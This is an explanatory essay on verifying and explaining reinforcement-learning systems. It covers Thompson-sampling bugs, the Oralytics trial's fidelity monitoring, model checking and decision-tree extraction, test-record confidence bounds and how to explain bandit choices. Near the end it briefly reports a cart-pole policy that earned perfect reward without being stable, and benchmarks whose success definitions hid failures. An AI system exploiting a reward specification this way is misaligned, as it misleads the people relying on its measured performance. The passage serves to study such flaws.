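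Even the three stronger implementations differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues traced three of these differences to the episode limit, which was longer in the original implementation, Baselines, than in the other two. In the game Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points, compared with about 0.9 million for each of the others, but its average dropped to about 0.85 million when it used their limit. The other six differences remain unexplained. Hundal and colleagues also used another implementation to repeat part of a published study of a different algorithm, and two of the three conclusions they tested changed.

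This method also has limits. A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, and two programs can agree because their developers made the same mistake.

Some visual tools show signs of trouble during training. Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, warn that reward can seem to rise while a model's performance falls, so their tool also plots measures such as "action confidence", which is 1 minus the entropy, or spread, of the agent's action probabilities. They argue that it approaches 1 as a well-behaved algorithm finishes training. But for algorithms that estimate the value of each action, the tool converts those values into probabilities with the standard softmax formula, which gives the weaker action some probability unless the gap in value is very large. The delivery robot's two actions have true values of 4.05 and 2. Even with perfect estimates, the formula gives them probabilities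 of about 0.89 and 0.11, so confidence stays at about 0.49 however long training continues. A developer who expected it to reach 1 would wrongly suspect a fault.

### What the evidence counts confirm

Thompson sampling is simple enough that a developer can check much of it by arithmetic. A developer can use the log that Vares and colleagues require to confirm that the algorithm chose the arm with the highest draw, that a success added 1 to that arm's α or a failure added 1 to its β, and that the other arms changed only through discounting.

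The dashboard lets users make the same checks by eye. In a run that Vares and colleagues present, one arm finds a relevant paper at step 235 and its α rises. The arm then has no further successes for a while, and discounting lowers its α. If the program credited rewards to the wrong arm, a count would rise in a dashboard row whose selection history had no matching stroke. If it did not record failures, β would never rise after an orange stroke. If discounting were switched off, the counts of idle arms would stay flat.

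An operator cannot tell from the counts whether the rewards are right. Suppose a click arrives late and the program records a failure. The log then contains a reward of 0, β rises by 1 and the selection history gets an orange stroke. All the plots agree because they come from the same mistaken entry. The operator can apply Gou and Lu's remedy here too, by comparing the log with a record kept elsewhere, such as the web server's list of clicks.

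### One random number for two arms

Some errors leave the rewards and counts correct and affect only which arm the algorithm chooses. A program can draw from a posterior by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and treating it as a percentile, so 0.35 gives the value that 35% of the posterior lies below. Each arm needs its own random number, but a programmer might mistakenly reset the generator to the same seed before each arm's draw, which gives every arm the same number.

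In the two-arm example, arm A has the posterior Beta(8,4) and arm B has Beta(2,2). With a shared number, the draws are as follows.

| Shared random number | A's draw | B's draw | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | A |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 | B |

B's posterior has a lower mean than A's but is wider, so B's draw exceeds A's only near the top of the range. The two draws are equal at a success rate of about 0.865, and about 5% of each posterior lies above that rate. The program therefore chooses B about 5% of the time, although the correct probability is 27.5%.

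Every check on the evidence counts still passes. Over many steps, A's draws follow A's posterior and B's draws follow B's, so the plots of draws against each arm's belief band look normal. The program always picks the arm with the highest draw, and its updates are correct. But it explores far too little, because B's uncertainty helps it win only when the random number shared by both arms is very high. With independent draws, B can also win when its own draw is moderate and A's is low.

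A frequency test exposes the error. The developer restores the saved state, Beta(8,4) and Beta(2,2), and reruns the decision 1,000 times with a new seed each time and no updates between runs. A correct program would choose B about 275 times, with a standard deviation of about 14. The faulty one would choose B about 50 times, roughly 16 standard deviations too few. Even 100 replays would usually be enough, since the expected counts would be about 27 and 5.

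Replaying the decision with its original seed would not reveal the error, because the program would make the same choice every time. Such a replay is useful for an audit because it shows that a decision is reproducible, but a faulty decision can be reproducible too. The test must also run the program's own sampling code, including the line that resets the generator, because a new sampler written for the test would not contain the mistake.

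The developer also needs to know the correct frequency. For two Beta posteriors with whole-number counts, a short calculation gives it, and here it is 25/91. For more complicated models, she would have to estimate it with a separately written sampler. The choice of state also matters, because if A had a thousand successes and B a thousand failures, both the correct and the faulty program would always choose A, and the test would miss the fault.

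A developer who suspects this error can also find it in the log by converting each draw to a percentile of its own posterior and comparing the arms. In the faulty program, the percentiles would match at every step. In the step described earlier, the draws of 0.62 for A and 0.71 for B have percentiles of about 35 and 80, so they did not come from a shared number. If both arms in the faulty program started from the flat prior, their first draws would also be identical, and a user who opened TS-Insight's snapshot of that step might notice. Later in the run, the posteriors differ, so the match is visible only after the conversion.

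### An idle arm that loses its prior

The problem with discounted Thompson sampling is different and concerns what the specification should be. The rule from Vares and colleagues discounts all of α and β, including the 1 that the flat prior contributes to each, so an arm that isn't pulled gradually loses its prior as well as its data.

With a discount factor of 0.99, an untried arm that starts at Beta(1,1) reaches about Beta(0.1,0.1) after 229 steps. Its mean stays at 0.5, but with α and β both below 1, the probability concentrates near 0 and 1, so draws tend to be extreme.

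| Steps idle | Posterior | Chance of a draw above 0.99 | Chance of beating an arm at Beta(90,10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1,1) | 1% | 10% |
| 69 | Beta(0.5,0.5) | 6% | 20% |
| 229 | Beta(0.1,0.1) | 32% | 40% |

The last column compares the idle arm with an established arm that succeeds 90% of the time. If the algorithm keeps choosing the established arm, its distribution settles near Beta(90,10), because a factor of 0.99 limits the total evidence to 100. By the last row, an arm with no data at all would beat the established arm two times in five.

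This is an extreme case. If these were the only two arms, the untried one would have at least a 10% chance of being selected at every step, so it would almost never go unselected for 229 steps. A long gap is more likely when an arm has been temporarily unavailable, such as an advertisement that its owner has paused.

Vares and colleagues cite Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, as the source of discounted Thompson sampling, but that algorithm treats the prior differently. It keeps a count of successes, S, and a count of failures, F, which both start at 0. It discounts only these counts and then draws from

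Beta(S + α₀, F + β₀),

where α₀ and β₀ are the prior. The prior is therefore back at full strength for every draw. With a flat prior, an idle arm returns to Beta(1,1) and goes no further.

Other versions also limit how uncertain an idle arm can become. SMPyBandits' *Policies.DiscountedThompson module*, an independent implementation of Raj and Kalyani's method, draws from Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). Russo and colleagues move each arm's α and β a fixed fraction of the way back towards chosen reference values at every step. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023), which uses bell-shaped posteriors, notes that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance must stay bounded, because otherwise the draws would stray from the expected reward.

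TS-Insight does no sampling. It plots the α and β values in an uploaded log, so the program that wrote the log determines whether the prior is added back. If the prior was flat, users can check this easily, because adding it back keeps both α and β at 1 or above. The tool's method for drawing the certainty region includes a rule for values of zero or less. Such values could not occur under Raj and Kalyani's algorithm with a flat prior, but the rule may be only a precaution.

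Whether a program that discounts the prior has a bug depends on the specification. Such a program follows the rule that Vares and colleagues state, which the evidence plot would confirm by showing the counts shrink on schedule, but it does not follow Raj and Kalyani's rule. The two rules also treat idle arms differently. If arm A stays idle at Beta(8,4), its mean remains 0.667 under the rule of Vares and colleagues but drifts back to 0.5 under Raj and Kalyani's.

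The difference is hard to see at any single step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and arm B, at Beta(2,2), has a success. Discounting everything gives Beta(2.8,1.8), while discounting everything except the prior gives Beta(2.9,1.9). With a factor of 0.99, each parameter differs by only 0.01. Few people would spot that on a plot whose axis runs to 100, but a short program that recalculates each update would detect it.

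### Algorithm fidelity in the Oralytics trial

A correct sampler can still fail in a live system if the software around it fails. The Oralytics clinical trial used a form of Thompson sampling to decide when to send people prompts about brushing their teeth. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team kept it running. After a pilot with 10 people, the main trial enrolled 70 participants at risk of dental disease. Each had a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. The algorithm decided whether to send a prompt twice a day, an hour before each usual brushing time, and it updated every Sunday using data from all participants.

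Trella and colleagues introduce the term algorithm fidelity for the algorithm's responsibility to protect participants and to keep the trial's data scientifically useful. Correct code alone doesn't ensure this. A correctly implemented Thompson sampling algorithm might stop sending prompts in some situation once it calculates a near-zero probability that they work there, which would leave the researchers with too few prompts to measure the effect. To prevent this, Trella and colleagues restricted the probability of sending a prompt to a range that excludes 0 and 1.

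The team planned for failures with fallback rules. Each time the algorithm made a decision, it also produced a 70-day schedule, so a phone that lost contact could keep following it. Entries for the first day used the participant's current data, those for the rest of the first two weeks used estimates for some values, and later ones set the probability of a prompt to 0.5. If any step of the selection procedure failed, the whole schedule used that same probability. If new data were malformed, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

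Monitoring software sorted problems into three levels of severity. Red problems, such as sending far too many prompts or failing to save records, harm participants or the data. Yellow problems prevent the algorithm from learning or personalising. Both triggered an immediate email to the engineers, though yellow problems were less urgent because participants still received prompts under the fallback rules. Green problems need to be documented so that researchers can allow for them in later analyses.

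One yellow problem appeared as enrolment grew. The algorithm's software began to exceed the limit on requests per minute set by the trial's main controller. The controller returned empty responses, so the algorithm could not get data on a participant's app use. The monitoring system detected the unreadable data and emailed the engineers, who found a more efficient way to make the requests.

Clinical staff found the other problem when they noticed on their dashboards that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm's software was working properly, but the main controller had not waited long enough to receive every schedule and had sent blank ones to some phones. The controller's engineers fixed this the next business day, and the algorithm team recorded the affected participants and decision times.

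Trella and colleagues class the blank schedules as green, although participants missed prompts they should have received. This makes sense only because algorithm fidelity covers problems that the algorithm itself causes. Their statement that the algorithm had caused no red problems by spring 2024 therefore does not mean that no participant had missed treatment. The blank schedules also resemble Gou and Lu's boundary faults, because what reached the phone differed from what the algorithm chose. Replaying the algorithm's decisions would not have revealed this difference.

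The team saved the states, actions, rewards, selection probabilities, random seeds and code versions for later analysis. The saved probabilities allow another frequency test. Among all decisions with a probability near 0.3, about 30% should have produced a prompt. TS-Insight's required log fields don't include selection probabilities or seeds, but a developer can calculate the probabilities from the α and β values.

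Two later papers report on the trial. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) says that it ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, nine more than the earlier figure. It adds that the team depended on a third party to develop and maintain the systems that supplied the app and brushing data. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes a resampling analysis of the trial data, used to reconsider design decisions and examine how the algorithm had behaved.

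Fallback rules and alerts cannot establish that the reward is right, so the Oralytics team addressed that separately. A reward based only on the next brushing session would lead the algorithm to send a prompt whenever it might help a little, even if people then learned to ignore prompts or dropped out. The team therefore defined the reward as brushing quality minus a penalty, which is zero when the algorithm sends nothing. A prompt incurs one penalty if the participant has been brushing well and has already had many prompts in the past week, and another if recent prompts exceed a separate threshold. These penalties are the designers' estimate of how much a prompt now weakens later ones. The trial's main analysis measures the effect of prompts on brushing itself, so a badly chosen penalty could make the algorithm send too many or too few prompts without changing the measure researchers use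 to judge them.

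## Proving that a trained policy meets a requirement

Verifying a trained policy means showing that its behaviour meets a requirement. This takes a model of the environment, a fixed policy, and a specification of the requirement. The specification may cover every run ("the robot never enters the stairwell") or a share of them ("the robot makes a delivery in at least 90% of runs"). Unlike a test, which samples some runs, a proof covers every run the model allows. It applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

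### A grid small enough to check by hand

Suppose a robot has to cross a wet floor to a goal beside a stairwell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A | B | Goal |
| Bottom row | Start | C | Stairwell |

One move in ten veers 90 degrees to the right of the intended direction. When this happens, a robot heading up lands one cell to the right, and a robot heading right lands one cell down. If a wall is in the way, the robot stays put. A run ends at the goal or in the stairwell. The requirement is that the robot falls into the stairwell in at most 5% of runs.

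The first step is to fix the policy. In this example, the robot goes up from Start and C, and right from A and B. With no choices left, the model becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. From Start, for example, the robot moves to A with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1.

Let p be the probability of ever reaching the stairwell from a given cell. Each cell's p is the average of the values for the cells that can come next:

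p(Start) = 0.9 p(A) + 0.1 p(C)
p(A) = 0.9 p(B) + 0.1 p(Start)
p(B) = 0.1 p(C)
p(C) = 0.9 p(B) + 0.1

The last two equations give p(C) ≈ 0.110 and p(B) ≈ 0.011, and the first two then give p(Start) ≈ 0.022. The robot falls in 2.2% of runs, so this policy meets the requirement. A policy that goes right from Start also needs only three moves if nothing goes wrong, but it always takes the robot through C. The robot then falls in 11.0% of runs, so that policy does not meet the requirement.

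If a policy chooses its actions at random, the checker weights each action's results by the probability that the policy takes it. A policy that goes up from Start 60% of the time and right 40% of the time falls in 5.7% of runs, which is more than the requirement allows. A checker that considered only the more likely action would report 2.2% and wrongly pass the policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) reports an extreme case in a version of the game Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 if the policy always took its most likely action, but 1 if it chose actions at random, as it did in practice. The full check covered five times as many states and took 1,313 seconds instead of 146.

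### Model checking

Model checking automates this calculation. The user writes the specification in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and the software explores every state the system can reach. *COOL-MC* (2022) introduced an open-source tool that does this for neural-network policies. The tool runs the network on the starting state to get an action, adds the states that action could lead to, and repeats this for each of them. Because it only uses the network's outputs, it works with any number of layers.

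Gross (2026) applied *COOL-MC* to a simulated network of three bridges that share a maintenance budget over 20 years. The full model had 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, but the trained policy could reach only 27,856 states, with 227,468 transitions. Checking this smaller model took 51 seconds and gave a 3.55% probability that a bridge would fail. The lowest achievable probability in the full model was 0, so the risk came from the trained policy.

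The method requires a finite set of states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. It also assumes the model's probabilities are correct. Gross warns that many probabilities in the bridge model are artificial, so the 3.55% figure does not describe real bridges. The developer must justify the link between the model and the training environment, because *COOL-MC* assumes no formal relation between them.

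Model checking can in principle cover a bandit that is still learning if the state includes the counts it learns from, because a fixed rule turns those counts into choices. But the number of states grows quickly. After 100 steps of ordinary Thompson sampling, two arms with rewards of 0 or 1 have 176,851 possible combinations of success and failure counts, and nine arms have more than 10²⁰. The model must also specify the arms' true success rates, which the operator doesn't know, so a useful proof would have to cover a range of them.

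### Reachability analysis of neural networks

A robot that measures distances has too many possible inputs to list, so researchers often verify a narrower property of a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The task is to prove that the network won't choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a stated margin of error. Exact methods search for a reading that breaks this rule, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the network's size.

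Reachability analysis is usually faster. It passes a range of inputs through the network and calculates bounds on the output. If the bounds exclude every unsafe output, the analysis proves the decision safe. If they include both safe and unsafe outputs, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too wide.

Suppose two neurons each pass on the same reading, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. A simple method that tracks each neuron's range separately doesn't account for the two values being equal, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5 in each half. More splits narrow it further, but each requires another calculation.

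Individually safe decisions don't guarantee a safe run, since small errors can build up. To verify a run, the analyst must model how the environment responds and alternate between bounding the network's actions and bounding the states they lead to. The excess width of these bounds usually accumulates over time, so long runs are much harder to verify than short ones.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) surveys uses of these and other methods for learned robot policies.

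| Method | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model of the environment | A wide range of requirements over time | A faithful model is rarely available, and the number of states can explode |
| Reachability by propagating sets | The robot reaches a target and avoids unsafe states | Needs an accurate model, usually without randomness |
| Certificate functions | The robot stays in a safe region or settles at a target | A certificate learned from data needs its own proof |
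| Run-time monitoring | The current run breaks a requirement, or is about to | Gives no guarantee before deployment |
| Falsification | A violation exists | Finding no violation proves nothing |

A certificate function assigns a number to each state. For example, if the number is negative in safe states and can never rise above zero as the system moves, a robot that starts safe stays safe.

Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly demonstrated set propagation on small simulated systems, such as simplified cars and quadrotors. Many verification tools handle only fairly small networks of standard types, while leading robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, for which verification has barely begun. Manganaris and colleagues expect practical methods to offer weaker guarantees, such as proof that a violation is unlikely rather than impossible.

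### Extracting a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with a policy that is easier to check, such as a decision tree. The tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle. Each test usually compares one input with a threshold, so the tree divides the input space into boxes and assigns a fixed action to each. *VESPA* (2026), which verifies and adapts tree policies, notes that the boundaries between a neural network's decisions lack this simple shape.

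*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The network first plays the game, and VIPER fits a tree to its choices. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead it to states the network may never have visited. VIPER records what the network would have done in those states, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

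VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would reduce the return more. The weight is the network's expected return minus the return from the worst action. For the delivery robot, whose two actions are worth 4.05 and 2, the weight would be 2.05. A state where both actions are equally good would have a weight of 0. On the Atari game Pong, this weighting produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score, whereas the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

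For each of five game states, Bastani and colleagues then measured how far the inputs could change before the tree changed its action. Each calculation took under 3 seconds. For a comparable neural network, Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

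### Readable policies can still be wrong

A policy that people can read may still need verification. Bastani and colleagues showed this with a simplified version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. They extracted a decision tree with only 31 nodes, which played perfectly in their tests. They then tried to prove that whenever the ball started in the upper half of the screen, it would return there within a fixed number of steps. If that were true, the same argument would apply again after each return, and the tree would never lose.

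The solver instead found that the controller could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. The researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added a rule at the top of the tree to correct it. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After either change, the solver proved that the controller never loses.

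The grid world is even simpler, with a policy of only four arrows. A readable policy like this shows what the system will do in each state but not which states will follow, so finding out whether the robot falls in 2.2% or 11.0% of runs takes a calculation that accounts for the wet floor.

Proving that a policy meets a requirement does not make the policy readable. A computer can check very large decision trees, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER can grow trees with so many nodes that people cannot work through the decisions themselves.

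### A proof about the tree is not a proof about the network

A proof about an extracted tree applies to the deployed policy only if the company deploys the tree itself, rather than using it as a surrogate for a network that stays in operation. In the simplified Pong game, the solver found a losing start for the tree that was not a losing start for the original network. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not know whether the network had others.

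A proof about the tree may not hold for the network, even if the two agree in most states. The two fixed policies for the grid world agree in three of the four cells where the robot has to choose, but one falls five times as often as the other. To carry the proof over, an analyst would have to verify the network itself, by showing either that it chooses the same action as the tree in every state it can reach or that any differences are harmless.

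Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used simulation to check whether results verified on decision trees hold for the networks they were extracted from. They trained networks to control groups of five to seven drones and extracted trees that matched 97.9% of the networks' choices. At that rate, a drone that makes 200 decisions in a run would depart from its tree about four times. Model checking showed that the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Simulations of the original networks gave results within 0.6 percentage points of the verified ones.

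This is good evidence, though only statistical, that the networks are safe in the simulator. The proof about the trees also rests on estimates, because the model represents each drone's neighbours by movement patterns from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they would need other techniques to guarantee that their figures are conservative.

### Decision trees as monitors in mobile networks

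Some researchers use "verification" for much weaker checks. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that control a mobile phone network. Open RAN is a design for the radio part of such networks that lets operators combine equipment and software from different vendors. Every 250 milliseconds, each agent divides radio capacity among three "slices", one each for fast data, large numbers of connected devices, and traffic that needs very short delays. It also decides how to schedule the users within each slice.

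The verifier runs beside the agent and receives the same measurements for each user (data rate, packets sent and data waiting to be sent). It uses decision trees to predict which slice the user belongs to, which the operator already knows. A well-trained agent should give each slice a recognisable pattern of service, so a wrong prediction may indicate that something has changed.

Soundrarajan and colleagues tested this on existing logs from two agents in an emulated city network, with 10,000 samples for each. The verifier was right 82% of the time for an agent trained to maximise data rates and 91% for one trained to keep queues short. The logs for the first agent contained few samples, so a generative model supplied more. Training the verifier took less than 0.1% of the samples used to train the agent.

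Soundrarajan and colleagues take the high accuracy as evidence that the agents behave robustly, but accuracy here measures how easy the slices are to tell apart. An agent could give every user in the short-delay slice the same terrible service, and a verifier trained on its logs would still identify that slice easily. The check includes no requirement, such as a maximum delay, and no model of how the network responds to an action. An operator who treated every mismatch as an alarm would also get about 1,800 alarms per 10,000 samples for the first agent, with no known fault. Soundrarajan and colleagues say that the method checks for consistent behaviour and gives no formal guarantees. It belongs with run-time monitoring, where its speed is an advantage.

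### What a clean test record shows

When a proof is out of reach, a developer can run the policy many times and count failures. Suppose there are none in n independent runs. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than this, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

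After 50 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 6%. After 300, it is about 1%. Showing that failures occur less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure. Bastani and colleagues played 50 games with their simplified Pong network and got a perfect average score, which is compatible with a true loss rate of one game in twenty.

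The developer doesn't need to know how the policy or the environment works, but the runs must be independent and resemble those in deployment. If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, 50 runs from the same start are one run repeated 50 times. The developer must also detect every failure.

The bound no longer holds once the policy changes, because the runs without failures came from the old policy. A bandit that updates after every reward never produces two runs of the same policy unless the developer freezes it or restarts it from the same state. Restarting tests the whole learning process from that state, but gives little evidence about how the algorithm will behave after another month of data.

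A change in the environment has the same effect. If the floor of the grid world becomes wetter and one move in five veers off course, the safer policy falls in 9.3% of runs instead of 2.2%. The operator cannot see this in the earlier test record, and the earlier proof no longer applies. However, an analyst with a model can repeat the calculation for other conditions. Here, the policy meets the 5% requirement as long as no more than about 14.8% of moves veer off course, so the operator can monitor that rate.

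### What explanation adds to proof

A failed proof may come with a counterexample, such as the losing start in Pong, but someone still has to work out what went wrong. The researchers traced that loss to a bad action in one region of the tree. After correcting it, they needed a new proof, because the change could have caused a loss elsewhere.

An explanation can also suggest a cause that turns out not to matter. In the bridge study, Gross measured how strongly small changes in each input affected the network's output. Among the three bridges, the condition of bridge 1 had the most influence. Gross then replaced its ten-point condition rating with three broad bands and checked the policy again. The probability of failure barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%, so the policy's safety did not depend on the exact rating, which the sensitivity scores alone would not have shown.

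Explanation is also useful after a successful proof. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, studied a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records, with 716 patient states and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Model checking showed that the best possible policy would save 87.51% of patients and the worst 63.3%. The trained network matched the best possible policy within the model.

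Removing the network's inputs one at a time showed that it relied most on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. A second method ranked this input as the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The network may instead use the dose to recognise which of the 716 states it is in, since each state has one fixed set of measurements. Either shortcut is harmless in the model but could fail with real patients who received the same dose and differ in other ways. The proof is still correct, and the explanation shows where its model needs checking.

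Finally, examining individual runs can show that the specification is wrong. Bastani and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart. The reward only required the pole to stay up, so the policy earned a perfect reward without being stable, meaning it did not reliably bring the system back to rest.

In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) found similar problems when they measured how narrowly simulated robots passed or failed each requirement. In one task, a robot had to put two mugs on two plates. The benchmark counted 45 successes in 50 runs for one policy, but in all five failures both mugs were on their plates, less than 4 mm outside the permitted distance. Another policy had 47 successes, but the robot kept meeting the goal throughout the following second in only 16 of them. A 3/n bound based on such a benchmark would apply only to failures as the benchmark defines them.

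Mensah and Kress-Gazit also had to revise their own first specification. They limited the contact force on the robot to 140 newtons, following a safety standard, and found that 42 of one policy's 49 successful runs at a stove exceeded it. Most of the violations were brief peaks as a finger pressed the stove's button. The simulator could measure the force and its duration, but the researchers had to decide which presses were acceptable. They wrote a new rule that allowed up to 280 newtons, provided the force fell below 140 again within half a second. Fifteen of the 49 runs broke the new rule, 14 of them by pressing for too long.

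## Why a bandit chose this option

The complete explanation of a single bandit choice consists of the data so far, the rule that turns the data into a choice and, if the rule is random, the draw. In the two-arm example, the data are 7 successes and 3 failures for A and 1 of each for B. The rule is Thompson sampling, which draws a value from each arm's posterior and picks the arm with the highest draw. The draws were 0.62 for A and 0.71 for B, so the rule chose B. Anyone with these facts can reproduce the choice.

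Changing the data, the rule or the draw one at a time shows how each affected the choice. If B's only success had been a failure, B's selection probability would have been 5.5% instead of 27.5%. A greedy rule would have chosen A from the same data. If A's draw had been above 0.71, as happens about 40% of the time, Thompson sampling would also have chosen A. An explanation therefore needs the draw to account for the choice of B on this occasion, and the data to show whether that choice was likely.

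### The snapshot at step 228

TS-Insight's single-step snapshot compares the arms' posterior means and draws. Vares and colleagues illustrate it with step 228 of a paper-screening run, where arm 8 had the highest mean but the algorithm chose arm 7, whose draw was close to 1 and higher than any other arm's. The snapshot lets a user see that arm 7 won because of its draw and that a greedy algorithm would have picked arm 8.

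This explanation is faithful, because the values come from the log and the algorithm did choose by comparing draws. But "its draw was highest" is not very informative, because Thompson sampling always chooses the arm with the highest draw.

The main thing missing from an explanation that gives only means and draws is the selection probability, which a user cannot work out from them. Suppose arm A had 31 successes and 15 failures, and arm B had 7 of each.

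| | Original data | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior of A | Beta(8,4) | Beta(32,16) |
| Posterior of B | Beta(2,2) | Beta(8,8) |
| Means of A and B | 0.667 and 0.5 | 0.667 and 0.5 |
| Draws of A and B | 0.62 and 0.71 | 0.62 and 0.71 |
| Selection probability of B | 27.5% | 11.8% |

The two snapshots would be identical, even though B is less than half as likely to win in the second case. Similarly, arm 7 might have won one in three repeats of step 228, or one in fifty. A developer could treat a one-in-three win as routine, but might want to check a one-in-fifty win for a fault.

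Vares attributes arm 7's draw to the high variance of its posterior. Users can check the variance in the dashboard's belief band, but not in the snapshot. A draw near 1 may also mean that discounting has greatly weakened the arm's prior, which makes extreme draws common. In AutoDiscover, according to Vares, an idle arm's counts shrink towards a floor that prevents division by zero. A developer should therefore check arm 7's α and β before attributing the draw to ordinary uncertainty.

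Adding the selection probability to the snapshot would be easy. Thompson sampling never computes it because, as *A Note on Information-Directed Sampling and Thompson Sampling* (2015) explains, the calculation is slow and the algorithm only needs a random draw. A dashboard that analyses a finished run has time to estimate it. Using the logged α and β values, a program could repeat step 228's draws 10,000 times and count how often arm 7 had the highest draw. The estimate's standard error would be at most half a percentage point.

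Arm 7 later yielded a relevant paper, and Vares describes the choice as a successful gamble. That success explains why the algorithm favoured arm 7 afterwards, but it does not explain the initial choice or show that the gamble had good odds.

### The exploration label

Vares calls the choice of arm 7 "a deliberate act of exploration". This follows a definition from Vares and colleagues, who count a step as exploitation if the chosen arm has the highest posterior mean and as exploration otherwise. The definition sorts steps consistently, but Thompson sampling never decides to explore. At every step, it runs the same code, which draws a value from each arm's posterior and chooses the arm with the highest draw. Suppose arm A has a higher posterior mean than arm B. If the draws are 0.75 for A and 0.58 for B, the algorithm chooses A and the step counts as exploitation. If they are 0.62 for A and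 0.71 for B, it chooses B and the step counts as exploration.

Murphy calls Thompson sampling a "sample-then-exploit" approach because at every step it randomly samples success rates and then acts as if they were true.

Some algorithms explicitly choose between exploring and exploiting. For example, the ε-greedy method first decides at random whether to explore, and its log could record that decision. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When should agents explore?*, studied agents that switch between modes of behaviour while playing Atari games. They observe that virtually all existing methods follow a single policy that changes gradually at best. If an agent has a separate exploration mode, "it was exploring" can be a factual description of what the program did. The chosen action may still not reveal the mode, since ε-greedy with two arms picks the one with the higher estimated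 reward in half of its random steps.

Researchers also disagree about what exploration is. In an appendix, Vares and colleagues define it as choosing more uncertain actions to refine knowledge. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) sets a model's first choice by hand and measures exploration as the probability that the model picks a different arm on the next turn. Suppose Thompson sampling chooses arm B twice in a row. Both definitions from Vares and colleagues would count the second choice as exploration, because B has the lower mean and the greater uncertainty, but the *Semantic Bandits* measure would not, because the arm did not change.

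The dashboard's label can be the opposite of what the purpose-based definition implies. Suppose a new arm has succeeded on its only try, so its posterior is Beta(2,1), with mean 0.667, while an old arm's posterior is Beta(60,40), with mean 0.6. Thompson sampling picks the old arm 36% of the time, and the dashboard would label those choices exploration, even though one more try would move the old arm's mean by less than 0.01. The algorithm would learn far more from trying the new arm, but the dashboard would label that choice exploitation.

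Exploration can also be a by-product of training. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) presents a contextual bandit that explores through early stopping, which ends a model's training before it fits the data too closely. In a simulation based on email promotions, stopping at different points led to different choices, mainly among arms that looked nearly equally good. The bandit needs no separate exploration step, so it would be wrong to explain a choice as the result of a decision to explore.

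### Upper confidence bounds

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives uncertainty an explicit role in the choice. UCB1, a standard version, gives each arm the score

observed success rate + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that arm and t is the total number of tries. The second term is the bonus. In the two-arm example, t is 12.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
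| Observed success rate | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Number of tries | 10 | 2 |
| Bonus | 0.705 | 1.576 |
| Score | 1.405 | 2.076 |

UCB1 chooses B, as Thompson sampling did with the draws above, but here the explanation doesn't involve chance. B's success rate is 0.2 lower than A's, but its bonus is 0.871 higher because the algorithm has tried B only twice. A developer can also use the explanation to make predictions and check them. For example, if B had 4 successes in 8 tries, UCB1 would choose A, which would score 1.460 to B's 1.350.

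"It chose B because it had tried B so little" is therefore a faithful explanation of this choice. Under Thompson sampling, the same statement would be only partly true. B's wide posterior makes both high and low draws more likely, and the algorithm would have chosen B only because its draw happened to be high.

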